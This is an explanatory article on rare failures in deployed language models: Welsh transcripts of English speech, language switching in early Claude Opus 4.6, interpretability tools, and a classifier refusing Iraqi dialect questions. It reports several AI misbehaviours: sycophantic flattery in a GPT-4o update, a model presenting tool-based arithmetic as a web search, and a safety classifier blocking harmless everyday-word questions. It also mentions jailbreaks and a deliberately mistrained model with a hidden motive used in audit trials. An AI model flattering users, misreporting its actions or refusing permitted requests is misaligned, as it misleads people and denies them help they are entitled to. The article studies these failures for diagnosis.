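# Rare failures in deployed language models and why testing misses them

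## What counts as a rare-case behaviour in a language model?

In August 2024, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT replied in Welsh to some people in Britain who had spoken to it in English. OpenAI attributed the fault to Whisper, its speech-to-text program, according to Business Insider's *ChatGPT appears to be getting confused again* (2024).

A rare-case behaviour is an unintended output that a language model produces in response to a very small share of all requests, however often it occurs on the inputs that trigger it. The trigger is the feature of an input or setting that makes the behaviour likely, such as an accent, a dialect word or a chosen personality. A failure can therefore barely affect a company's overall figures but still spoil half the conversations of the few people whose requests include the trigger.

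There is no agreed rate below which a behaviour counts as rare, and recorded cases vary widely in frequency. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured what they call calculator hacking, in which a model uses a web-browsing tool to do sums and presents this as a search. They found it in 35.2 of every 100,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, or about one in 2,800. The rate of a single fault can also vary widely between services. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes an error in August 2025 that sent some requests for its Claude models to the wrong servers. The error initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, but on Google's cloud service it stayed below 0.0004%, or one in 250,000.

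### How a deployed model produces an answer

A language model is a program that takes text and calculates a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Most systems exclude the least likely tokens before the draw. Anthropic keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, to avoid nonsense.

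A language model's answers are sampled at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines the elicitation probability as the chance that a particular prompt produces a given behaviour. If a prompt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a bad answer, a tester who tries it once will almost certainly see nothing wrong.

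Besides the user's message, the text that enters the model includes the earlier turns of the conversation and usually a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions from the company. When a ChatGPT user chose the "Nerdy" personality, the hidden text told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor", according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Small edits to this text can make the model perform worse. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the instructions of Claude Code, its programming assistant, that set word limits on the model's messages. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later included one on which the line lowered the score by 3%, and the company removed it after four days, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

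Other programs run between the user and the model. In voice mode, a speech recogniser transcribes what it detects, and the model answers the transcript. Safety classifiers, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes as smaller automated AI systems, check for dangerous requests and outputs. When a classifier flags a biology request sent to Fable 5, the software passes the request to a less capable model, Opus 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers on Opus 5 and its successor, Opus 5.5, also check stored memory, files and web search results, so something the user didn't write can trigger a flag.

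Rare-case behaviour can also depend on the hardware a model runs on. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips, each of which needs its own optimisations, and an error in one of these optimisations can change the output even when the model stays the same. ChatGPT produced nonsensical sentences in February 2024 for a similar reason. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes them to low-level code that gave wrong results on certain configurations of graphics processors.

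A fault in the model and a fault in the software around it look the same to a user, but a company has to repair them differently. Engineers can usually withdraw faulty software within hours or days of finding it, whereas a behaviour the model learned in training may need new training to remove.

### How training shapes behaviour

A model's probabilities come from training. The developer first trains a base model to predict the next word across a vast body of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the two steps that follow. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on ideal responses written by people or existing models, which makes similar answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes higher-scoring answers more probable and lower-scoring ones less so. The signals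 measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weighting of these signals strongly affects the finished model.

Both steps adjust the probabilities of outputs but don't forbid any. Training can therefore make a bad answer very unlikely on prompts that resemble the training data without necessarily making it unlikely on other prompts.

Rewards can also affect a model's behaviour well outside the setting the developer intended, as happened with the "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI used one reward signal to encourage its playful style. An audit of the training data found that in 76.2% of the datasets, this signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without those words. The reward applied only when the "Nerdy" instructions were present, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion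 in answers without those instructions. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the examples used to fine-tune a later model, GPT-5.5, and describes a loop in which a model's own answers are reused as training data and strengthen the habit. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI understood the cause, so the company had to add an instruction against mentioning goblins to its programming tool, Codex.

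### Three patterns of failure

The behaviours that end up as a tiny fraction of all requests get there in different ways.

Some rare-case behaviours happen often, but only on a very small set of inputs. A Finnish speaker complained on OpenAI's user forum, in a post titled *ChatGPT voice mode translating to my local language when speaking English*, that the app turned their English into Finnish, sometimes into gibberish, and answered in Finnish. The user guessed that this happened about 20% of the time. Even at half that rate, the app would fail several times a week for this speaker while working for nearly everyone else. Dialects can also be triggers, which is why *Mizan* (2026), a test of language models for Iraq, scores each model separately in standard Arabic and Iraqi Arabic and treats the gap between the two scores as a main result.

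Others are low-probability outputs, which can follow any input. For about a week from 25 August 2025, Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in its answers to English questions. Anthropic found that a change meant to speed up the service had given high probability to words that should almost never appear. The user's question did not cause this, and rewording the question would not have prevented it. The fault arose only on servers with one type of chip, which neither users nor testers who looked only at prompts could see. Whether a failure seems random therefore depends partly on what the observer can see. A model can also produce low-probability outputs when its software is working correctly. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* gives the hypothetical case of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training, that fails in thousands of attempts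 during an evaluation but works after a million in real use.

A slight shift in behaviour is harder to identify, because it is spread over many answers and each may look fine on its own. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it more eager to please. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin" began as a milder shift of the same sort. Use of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but it had been so rare before that OpenAI did not find the increase alarming.

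Strictly, a shift like this becomes a rare-case behaviour only when someone sets a threshold and counts the answers that cross it. The behaviour may be common if the threshold is "contains some flattery", but the same model may cross a threshold of "urges the user into a reckless decision" only once in many thousands of answers.

Real cases do not always stay within one pattern. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, roughly 78 times the rate per response in the rest of the traffic, which looks like a narrow trigger. The other third of the mentions came from users who had never chosen the personality, and for them the change was a slight shift in vocabulary.

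### Why the overall rate is not enough

Suppose that a company finds some failure in one of every 100,000 answers, and consider a person who gets ten answers a day.

A failure rate of one in 100,000 requests could come from a narrow trigger, such as an accent that is present in one request in 20,000 and causes a fifth of those requests to fail. A speaker with that accent who makes ten requests a day would get about two bad answers daily, while speakers without it would never see this failure. If the failure is instead a low-probability output that is equally likely on every request, a user making ten requests a day would wait about 27 years for it on average. Hardly anyone would see it twice, and anyone who reported it would struggle to reproduce it.

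A failure rate means something different when the model's behaviour has shifted slightly across all its answers. Suppose the company counts answers that flatter the user past an agreed limit. A user who reads ten answers a day would still wait decades to see one, but all the answers they read in the meantime lean a little further towards agreement than they used to. The counted failures are the extreme end of a change that affects every user.

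The server error at Anthropic shows that an overall failure rate can be a poor guide to which users are affected. The error affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some fared much worse than others because after one request had gone to a wrong server, their follow-up messages were likely to go there too. A rate also doesn't measure how harmful the failures are. Workable instructions for a chemical weapon in one of 100,000 answers would be an emergency, even though a stray Thai greeting at the same rate would do little harm.

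### The usual sequence of checks

Pre-release testing means all the evaluations, expert trials and audits that a developer carries out before releasing a model to the public. It normally starts with evaluation sets, which are fixed collections of prompts, each with a scoring method, used to measure the model's behaviour. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether each answer shows the behaviour in question.

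The choice of grader can have a large effect on a test's results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a program is fast, cheap and consistent but tends to reject good answers in an unexpected form. A model handles free text better, but its verdicts vary and need calibration against human ones. Human experts set the standard but are slow and expensive. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on a test called CORE-Bench, partly because the grader marked "96.12" as wrong when the expected answer was "96.124991…". It scored 95% after the test was repaired and the software around the model was made less restrictive. Errors of that size would hide any behaviour that appears in one answer out of thousands.

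Evaluation sets test how a model behaves on prompts that somebody thought to include. They can expose a narrow trigger very efficiently, but only if the trigger is in the set. They can miss low-probability outputs because an evaluation may cover thousands of answers, while a released model handles billions of requests a day. A slight shift in behaviour will show only if a grader scores the quality that has shifted.

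Expert trials come next or run at the same time. OpenAI's staff talk with each new model, in what they call "vibe checks", to judge whether it seems helpful and respectful. For the most advanced models and for risky new products, specialists inside and outside the company also do red teaming, in which they deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. People can notice a change of tone that nobody has written a test for. But they can hold only a limited number of conversations, and they bring their own accents and habits of phrasing to them.

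*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a newer check, in which OpenAI takes recent conversations with an earlier model, deletes that model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Graders then look for failures in the replacements. These prompts are much closer to what real people send than hand-written ones are, but OpenAI estimates that the method cannot measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

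After these checks a company may run an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the developer compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. These are averages, which rare failures barely change. If one answer in 100,000 failed and every affected user pressed thumbs-down, the share of answers rated thumbs-down would rise by a thousandth of a percentage point. An A/B test is also partly a release, because the people in it are real users and any fault it uncovers has already reached some of them.

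Gradual release extends the same idea. Anthropic sends changes first to small "canary" groups, and after its problems with Claude Code in 2026 it promised "soak periods", in which a change must run for a while before it reaches more users. How much a company can observe this way depends on how long it waits before expanding the release. OpenAI, for example, released the flattering version of GPT-4o to all users over two days.

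After a model is released, the remaining way to find failures is monitoring, in which people or automated systems review production traffic or other model transcripts. Production traffic is the requests real users send to a released model and the answers it gives. It contains accents, half-finished sentences and odd settings that no test designer foresaw, in far greater numbers than any test. But users encounter the failures first, and their complaints can be hard to interpret. When people began to report worse answers from Claude in early August 2025, Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could open to check.

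## Why would a model answer English speakers in another language?

When a model answers English speakers in another language, the fault could lie in any of several stages of its training or, in a voice system, any of several programs. Two cases have a fairly well-documented cause. In 2024, ChatGPT gave spoken replies in Welsh to people who asked questions in English. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, early checkpoints of the model (copies saved partway through training) sometimes answered typed English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic, Chinese or Korean. Both faults seem to come from training data that paired English with the wrong language, but they arose in different components, and only the Welsh one is known to have reached the general public.

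### From an English question to a Welsh reply

The original voice mode in ChatGPT chained three models together, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). A speech recogniser transcribed what the user said, a language model wrote an answer, and a third model turned that answer into speech. OpenAI now acknowledges that such a chain could lose information between models.

Whisper did the transcribing. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. Software cuts the recording into 30-second segments and converts each into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong the sound is at each pitch over time. One half of Whisper, the encoder, processes the chart, and the other half, the decoder, writes tokens one at a time, much as a language model does, except that the sound also affects each choice. Before writing any words,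 the decoder predicts a token for the language, from a list of 99. The next token sets the task, which is either to transcribe the speech or to translate it into English.

Each token the decoder writes depends on the ones before it. Once it has written the tokens for "Welsh" and "transcribe", Welsh words become far more likely than English ones, even if the speaker used English. One wrong choice at the start can therefore put the whole segment into the wrong language.

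Whisper was translating English into Welsh, which its developers had never set out to teach it. The translation examples they collected were all from other languages into English. A user in the thread *ChatGPT continues to spontaneously switch to Welsh language* found that the transcript was an accurate Welsh version of what they had said. A contributor to *Whisper translates into Welsh*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, assumed roughly that the output was a nonsensical string of Welsh words that sounded like the English ones, and compared it to speaking German to a phone assistant set to English. The Finnish speaker whose English came out in Finnish did sometimes get gibberish.

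A language model that receives a question in Welsh should normally answer in Welsh, and ChatGPT did. In the same thread, someone described asking ChatGPT why it kept changing language. It once answered that the user had spoken Welsh, then withdrew this when challenged. The original answer makes sense because the language model had no access to the sound, only to a transcript in Welsh.

OpenAI blamed Whisper and advised affected users to change the speech setting from "auto-detect" to English, according to AOL's *ChatGPT responds to English queries in Welsh*. The advice fits Whisper's design, since a fixed setting can supply the language token that the decoder would otherwise predict. AOL also blamed GPT-4o's new voice interface, probably mistakenly. Only a small group of subscribers had the new voice mode at the time, according to Business Insider, and that mode handled sound within a single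 model instead of passing it along a chain of models.

The fault was therefore in the software around the language model. But Whisper is also a trained model, so engineers could not fix the fault by deleting a bad line of code.

### How English speech came to count as Welsh

Whisper's developers collected 680,000 hours of recordings from the internet, each with a transcript. That was far too much to check by hand, so they used one program to guess the language of the speech and another to guess the language of the transcript. If the languages matched, they used the recording as an example of transcription. If the languages differed and the transcript was in English, they used the recording as an example of translation into English. They discarded the rest.

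This exception works well for a Welsh interview with English subtitles. But when the program mistakes English speech for Welsh, an English recording with English captions enters the training data as translated Welsh. Radford and colleagues discovered the problem because Whisper translated Welsh much worse than they expected from 9,000 hours of data, which was apparently more than they had for French, Spanish or Russian. It scored only 13 on BLEU, a scale up to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches a reference version. When they inspected the recordings, they found that most of the supposed Welsh was English.

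OpenAI offered this mislabelling as the reason for a poor translation score and did not mention any risk to English speakers. But the program that mislabelled the recordings also supplied the language tokens that Whisper learned to predict, so training reinforced the answer "Welsh" for thousands of hours of English speech. OpenAI published the facts that help explain the later fault about twenty months before newspapers reported it.

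If more than half of the 9,000 hours were English, at least 4,500 hours of English speech were mislabelled as Welsh. Whisper also learned from about 438,000 hours of correctly labelled English, which is the total minus 117,000 hours of transcribed speech in other languages and 125,000 hours of translation. So roughly 1% to 2% of the English speech in the training data carried a Welsh label. Radford and colleagues do not report which English recordings were mislabelled. If the errors were spread evenly across English speakers, everyone would face a small chance of a Welsh transcript. If they fell mostly on certain accents or on poor recordings, people who sounded like that would face a much larger chance and everyone else almost none.

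Whisper's published test results do not show how often it mistook English for Welsh either. The researchers tested it on Fleurs, a collection of recordings in 102 languages, 82 of which also appeared in its training data. Whisper named the right language 80.3% of the time on those 82, but that figure is an average across all of them.

Many of the internet transcripts in the same training data included speakers' names, so Whisper also often added names, nearly always wrong ones. The developers noticed this and fixed it during development by briefly training Whisper on transcripts without names. Wrong names could appear for any speaker, which probably made them easier to notice than Welsh transcripts that appeared only for some people.

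### Was accent the trigger?

Forum users soon suspected that accents were the cause, and some evidence supports this. In *I live in Wales but speak English. ChatGPT is confused*, a user in France reported that ChatGPT usually kept to whichever language they were speaking, but turned their English into French if they spoke it with a very strong French accent. This is the closest thing to an experiment in these threads, since the accent changed while the speaker and country stayed the same. Another person with a Welsh accent also got Welsh after living in England for 29 years, so the problem was not limited to people living in Wales.

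A Welsh accent was not necessary either. The person who started that thread had moved to Wales from England five years earlier and "couldn't sound more English". A user in Australia had a southern English accent. These reports rule out the simplest theory that Whisper mistook only Welsh-accented English for Welsh, but they are compatible with the broader theory that British accents raise the chance of the Welsh token. Nearly everyone who described their voice while complaining about Welsh had a British accent. But people who post complaints are not a representative sample, and nobody counted the British speakers for whom voice mode worked.

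Some users blamed their location instead. The person in Wales wondered whether ChatGPT was guessing a language from their internet address, and another contributor recalled recent changes of that kind. The reports from England and Australia count against this, as does one from a user who sent an English recording straight to Whisper through OpenAI's programming interface and got Welsh back. The Finnish speaker's report fits both theories, because a Finnish accent and a Finnish location would favour the same language.

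Accent alone cannot explain the fault, because it came and went for people whose accent did not change. The user in Wales had entire sessions without it. An accent may raise the elicitation probability but leave it far below 1, and other features of a recording may matter too. One of this user's questions that came out in Welsh, "how is it made", was only four words long, which gives a recogniser little audio from which to identify the language. A contributor to *Whisper translates into Welsh* thought that "fuzzy" English might resemble Welsh on a spectrogram, and wondered whether audio compression made a difference. To test these explanations, someone would have to record the same sentences in several accents and at several noise levels, run each recording many times and count the Welsh transcripts. None of these accounts includes such a test.

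Users also disagreed about the remedy. Choosing English in the settings ended the problem for some, but others had the problem even though they had chosen English from the start. One found that the setting stopped the Welsh replies but not the Welsh transcripts, which fits another contributor's suspicion that ChatGPT was not passing the setting on to Whisper. If written instructions didn't reach Whisper either, that would explain why they often did so little. The user in Wales told ChatGPT many times never to use Welsh, but that instruction went to the language model, which received the transcript only after the error had happened.

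### What is known about later voice systems

Free and paying users continued to complain about unexpected Welsh until at least January 2025. Other posts in *ChatGPT continues to spontaneously switch to Welsh language* describe a year of switches to Malay, and a conversation in which ChatGPT replied in English throughout but the transcript of the user's words was in Welsh.

OpenAI's newer transcription model, gpt-4o-transcribe, had similar trouble. In *Issue with gpt-4o-transcribe detecting wrong language*, a post on a Microsoft support forum, Raphael (2025) reported that the model was transcribing customers' English as Chinese and their Chinese as Malay. It had worked well until the week before, and Raphael's team had changed nothing. The customers' accents had presumably not changed either, so a change to the model or the service is a more likely cause. An anonymous reply blamed the move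 to a new version and said the model treated a request for English as a preference, not a rule. That reply is weak evidence because it is unsigned and cites no test.

ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a model from the GPT-4o period until July 2026 (Willison, 2026, *8th July 2026*). OpenAI then replaced it with GPT-Live, which listens and speaks at the same time and passes harder questions to another model. OpenAI warns that GPT-Live may have a non-native accent or gaps in fluency in certain languages. The company's announcement reports tests of conversational flow, science questions, web research, telephone support and safety, but gives no figure for how often the model mistakes the speaker's language. More than 150 million people a week use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features, so a fault affecting one in 100,000 of them would reach 1,500 people.

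Such a fault might also be harder to diagnose than it was in 2024, when users could see from a Welsh transcript of an English question that the transcription step had failed. A model that works directly on sound does not have to produce a transcript before it answers.

### Language switching in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6

The prompts in Anthropic's case were typed, so no speech recogniser was involved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, mentions the behaviour twice. A small group of outside customers tried early versions and reported, among other things, occasional unexpected changes of language. A separate section describes English prompts that drew replies in other languages in "some environments". The *System Card* gives no rate and does not explain whether the customers or Anthropic's staff noticed the problem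 first.

Anthropic also doesn't say in that section whether the released model still switches languages. It attributes the behaviour to "earlier versions", which implies that the problem had gone or become very rare. It does report that the final model is much less likely to recall instructions from a fictional company, as an early version did, but it gives no such assurance about language switching. The switching was a fault in the model itself. People found it before release, and a few outside customers encountered it during the trial.

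The system card gives the example of a short, informal English message that mentions vodka, which an early version of the model answered in Russian. The obvious guess is that the model associated vodka with Russia. To check this, Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal state word by word, using a tool that turns it into readable text.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

The system card calls the tool an activation oracle. Three months later, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) renamed it and explained how they trained it.

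As a language model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. Activations encode what the model has worked out so far, but nobody can read them directly. A natural language autoencoder translates them into sentences using two more copies of the same model. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, has to reproduce the activation from the description alone. If it comes close, the description must have contained much of the information in the activation.

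The two copies train together. Call the original activation h and the reconstructor's version ĥ. The error is ‖h − ĥ‖², the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. The reconstructor learns by moving its output closer to h. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that rises as the error falls. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the share of variance explained:

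share explained = 1 − (average error ÷ average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always guessed the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This goal does not require the descriptions to make sense to people. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early trials the text became garbled while the score went up. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries that another Claude model had written, and added a penalty to keep the verbaliser's text readable. Later they checked for hidden codes by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information lay in the ordinary meaning of the words.

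A rhyming experiment gives some evidence that the descriptions are connected to what the model does next. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model's most common rhymes changed from "rabbit" to "mouse" and "house", although the method worked only about half the time.

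The descriptions also contain falsehoods. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plainer account of the same work, includes an example in which the description of the couplet quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check such claims against the source texts. Claims were more often right when they described a text's general theme than when they gave names or quotations, and when they recurred at several tokens than when they appeared once. Further training did not make false claims rarer. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and try to confirm anything important by other means.

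### What the model had inferred about its users

In the vodka example, the theme of Russian appeared before the word "vodka". At the earlier word "next", the tool described the text as opening in Russian. It made this up, since the whole prompt was in English. A few words later, it described a message in broken English, "likely translated from Russian". The Russian theme is still informative, because it recurred and came before the only obvious clue.

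The researchers also checked this with a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into a fixed set of features that each tend to correspond to some concept. A feature for Russia became active at the word "next" there too. This agreement matters because the verbaliser began as a copy of an early Opus 4.6, and could have added the idea of Russia itself if that copy had the same tendency to mistake English writers for Russian speakers. A sparse autoencoder performs a much simpler calculation, which leaves less room for such additions.

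When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so the mention of vodka was not necessary to trigger the Russian reply. But this test used a single prompt and does not show which features of the English did matter.

The team then studied five transcripts, one each for a switch to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. They generated descriptions throughout each transcript and searched them for the names of languages. The language of the eventual reply came up long before the model wrote anything in it. Other foreign languages hardly came up at all, so the tool was not simply mentioning foreign languages at random. But the sample is small, and because it includes only transcripts in which the model switched, it cannot show how often the model made the same inference about a user and answered in English anyway.

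### Translated prompts with untranslated replies

The model settled on a language so early, and on so little evidence, that the researchers suspected an error in its fine-tuning data. They guessed that someone had translated the prompts of non-English conversations into English but left the replies untranslated. When they searched the training data, they found matching examples.

Such pairs could cause the behaviour. Suppose a model trains on one English prompt whose ideal reply is in Russian and another whose ideal reply is in Korean. To predict the replies, it has to infer from the English alone which language each prompt came from. The only clues may be small traces of translation, such as a missing article or an unusual word order. Training therefore teaches the model to detect these traces and reply in the language they suggest. The model may do the same when a real user's English has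 similar traces, so English that looks non-native could trigger the behaviour even if the writer is a native speaker.

The researchers described the faulty data before they found it, which makes their explanation much more convincing than one fitted to the data afterwards, but does not prove it. They do not report the number of faulty pairs or the result of training a model without them, which would be the decisive test.

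Wrong labels may explain another of the model's oddities. On some mathematics problems, Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out the correct answer and then wrote a wrong one. In one case, it worked out 24 and wrote 48. Anthropic's researchers suspected that it had memorised problems that came with incorrect answers, and they used the same tool to investigate.

Natural language autoencoders are better suited to diagnosing a known fault than to finding an unknown one. The tool writes about 500 tokens to describe each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Someone must first notice a Russian reply and select that conversation for analysis. Even then, the tool may not reveal the cause. In one trial, an automated investigator tried to discover the hidden motive of a deliberately mistrained model without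 seeing its training data. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% without it.

Both the Welsh and the Russian replies began with training data that attached the wrong language to English examples, and each model learned to repeat the error on similar English. The two problems need different repairs. ChatGPT's language model responded sensibly to a wrong transcript, so a language setting that reliably reached Whisper could have prevented most of the trouble without retraining. In Opus 4.6, the model that wrote the answer had itself learned the error, and there was no earlier step to correct. Knowing the cause does not guarantee a quick repair. OpenAI's researchers had found their mislabelled recordings by 2022, but English speakers were still getting Welsh transcripts in 2025.

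### When the user changes language mid-conversation

A model can also reply in an unwanted language because of how it weighs the user's latest message against the rest of the conversation. Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026) tested this in *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring* with 182 English conversations of 3 to 19 turns. They translated the conversations into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic, then changed the language of only the user's last message. Five models released in 2024 and 2025 wrote the next reply, and another model judged which language each reply was in.

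| Model | Followed a switch from English to another language | Followed a switch back to English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.6% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.3% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.3% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.1% | 7.7% |
| Command R+ | 89.3% | 0.8% |

All five models usually followed a user who switched from English to another language. They differed sharply when the earlier conversation was in another language and the last message was in English. GPT-5 nearly always answered in English, while Claude Opus 4.5 did so in only about 56 of 728 conversations. Gemini 3 Pro returned to English 82.4% of the time after short conversations but only 60.9% of the time after long ones.

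Kim and colleagues also tested two of the models on four switches between languages other than English. GPT-5 followed the user at least 96% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 followed 81.3% of switches from Spanish to Arabic but only 19.2% of those from Arabic to Spanish, so a general preference for the earlier language cannot fully explain its behaviour.

Failure to understand the last message does not explain it either, because each model completed the tasks about as accurately after a switch as when the whole conversation was in the other language, although GPT-5's accuracy dropped somewhat more. Kim and colleagues therefore think the models learned this choice of language as a policy, perhaps from training that rewards consistency, but they did not test this explanation. Their method is also limited because the models continued ready-made conversations instead of live ones, and Google Translate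 produced the translations, with a model correcting about 18% of the turns.

Instructing Claude Opus 4.5 in the system prompt always to answer in the language of the latest message made almost no difference. It returned to English 7.1% of the time with the instruction and 7.7% without it. This instruction reached the right model, whereas orders to ChatGPT's voice mode never to use Welsh probably failed because they went to the wrong program.

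Kim and colleagues cite earlier tests by Marchisio and colleagues, which found that Llama and Mistral models often answered in an unintended language. Those tests used single questions, so they would not have revealed a model returning to an earlier language, which can happen only from the second turn of a conversation.

It is debatable whether staying in the earlier language is a fault. Someone who asks one question in English during a long Spanish conversation may want the reply in Spanish, unless they have given up on Spanish. But this behaviour could prolong a fault like the Welsh one. A single mistaken transcript puts a Welsh exchange into the conversation, and the model might then continue in Welsh after the speech recogniser has gone back to English.

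## How do dialects trigger refusals and worse answers?

In September 2026, a team that had developed a test for Iraq reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned nothing when asked about certain everyday Iraqi words, because its safeguards had classed the questions as a cybersecurity risk. Studies of English dialects have mostly found a milder problem, in which models answer but make more mistakes. One study reported fewer refusals when the user wrote in dialect.

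### Seven questions without an answer

The Iraqi test, *Mizan*, contains 340 questions and tasks that native speakers wrote and reviewed. None were translated from existing tests, because a translated question reflects the translator's choices more than the way people talk. A program can score 190 of the items: 50 questions on understanding the dialect, 50 on knowledge of Iraq, 50 Iraqi official letters from which the model has to extract details, and 40 questions in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in books and news. The developers tested 27 models under the same conditions.

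Fable 5 got every standard Arabic question right but came only sixteenth overall. Many of its misses on the Iraqi questions were empty replies rather than wrong answers. An empty reply can mean that a model ran out of space, so the test software tried again with four times as much. The same seven questions still got empty replies in three separate runs. They asked about words such as *hassa* ("now"), *khosh* ("good"), *jahhal* ("children") and *chaykhana* ("tea house"). Fable 5 answered nearly all the other comprehension questions correctly, and the remaining 26 models did not refuse any questions.

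The seven refusals explain Fable 5's low rank. The Iraqi score is an average over 150 items, so seven correct answers instead would have raised it by about 4.7 points, from 77.3 to 82.0, level with Anthropic's Opus 5.

The developers had reached Fable 5 through a gateway, a service that connects customers to many companies' models. Because the gateway might have blocked the questions, they also sent the questions directly to Anthropic's programming interface, or API. Both routes returned the same record, which gave the category "cyber", cited restrictions on "violative cyber content" and contained no output from the model. This rules out the gateway as the source of the refusals but doesn't show which part of Anthropic's system refused, since both routes lead there.

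### Did the model refuse, or a classifier?

Mizan's developers attribute the problem to safety training data that leaves out the dialect, which would make ordinary Iraqi words look anomalous. They don't clearly distinguish the model's behavior from that of the filters around it.

Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), does distinguish a refusal by the model from a block by a safety classifier. Both carry the label "refusal", but a category such as "cyber" identifies the classifier responsible. The guide's sample of a blocked reply has the same wording about "violative cyber content". A classifier therefore almost certainly stopped the Iraqi questions before Fable 5 wrote a word. The fault was in the software around the model, in a released product.

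Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in which the company's cyber classifiers deliberately block requests that are probably benign so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In June it also trained a new classifier to close a loophole that Amazon's researchers had found, accepting that it would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

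A wide margin explains why a classifier blocks doubtful requests, but not why a question about "khosh" looked doubtful. Unfamiliar vocabulary is a plausible reason, but Mizan's developers did not test it, and the classifier let through 44 of the 50 comprehension questions in the same dialect. All the refused questions asked for the meaning of a common word, whereas the comprehension part also covers idioms, grammar and inference. So the trigger may be a dialect word combined with a request to explain it. One test would be to replace only the Iraqi word in a question with a standard word, a word from another dialect or an invented one, and see which versions the classifier blocks. Anthropic could also run the seven questions on Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

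### How many users could this affect?

Six of the seven refusals fell among the 50 comprehension questions, a rate of 12%. With so few questions, the true rate for questions of this kind could be quite different. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates after observing a proportion p in n trials:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For a 12% refusal rate on 50 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 24%. The repeated runs do not narrow it, because they used the same questions. The interval also doesn't apply to what Iraqis ask in daily life, since native speakers have little reason to ask a chatbot what a word like "now" means. The other 100 scored items on the Iraqi side produced only one refusal.

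The contrast with standard Arabic is also weaker than it looks, because only 20 of the standard Arabic questions tested comprehension. If the six refusals had been distributed at random among all 70 comprehension questions, the chance that none would have involved standard Arabic is about 12%. The content of the refused questions is better evidence that the dialect mattered, since it is hard to see what else would connect the word for "tea house" with hacking.

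The result for a user would have depended on how they reached the model. Anthropic's own apps normally pass a blocked cyber request to an older model, Opus 4.8, and show a notice, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. An Iraqi using the Claude app would probably have got an answer, although the rest of the conversation would have stayed on the older model. The API does not switch models by default. Bricken and colleagues warn that developers must request the switch in every call, and that features such as retry buttons, which often build their own requests, can leave it out. Someone using another company's app could have received no answer, and sending the same question again would not have helped.

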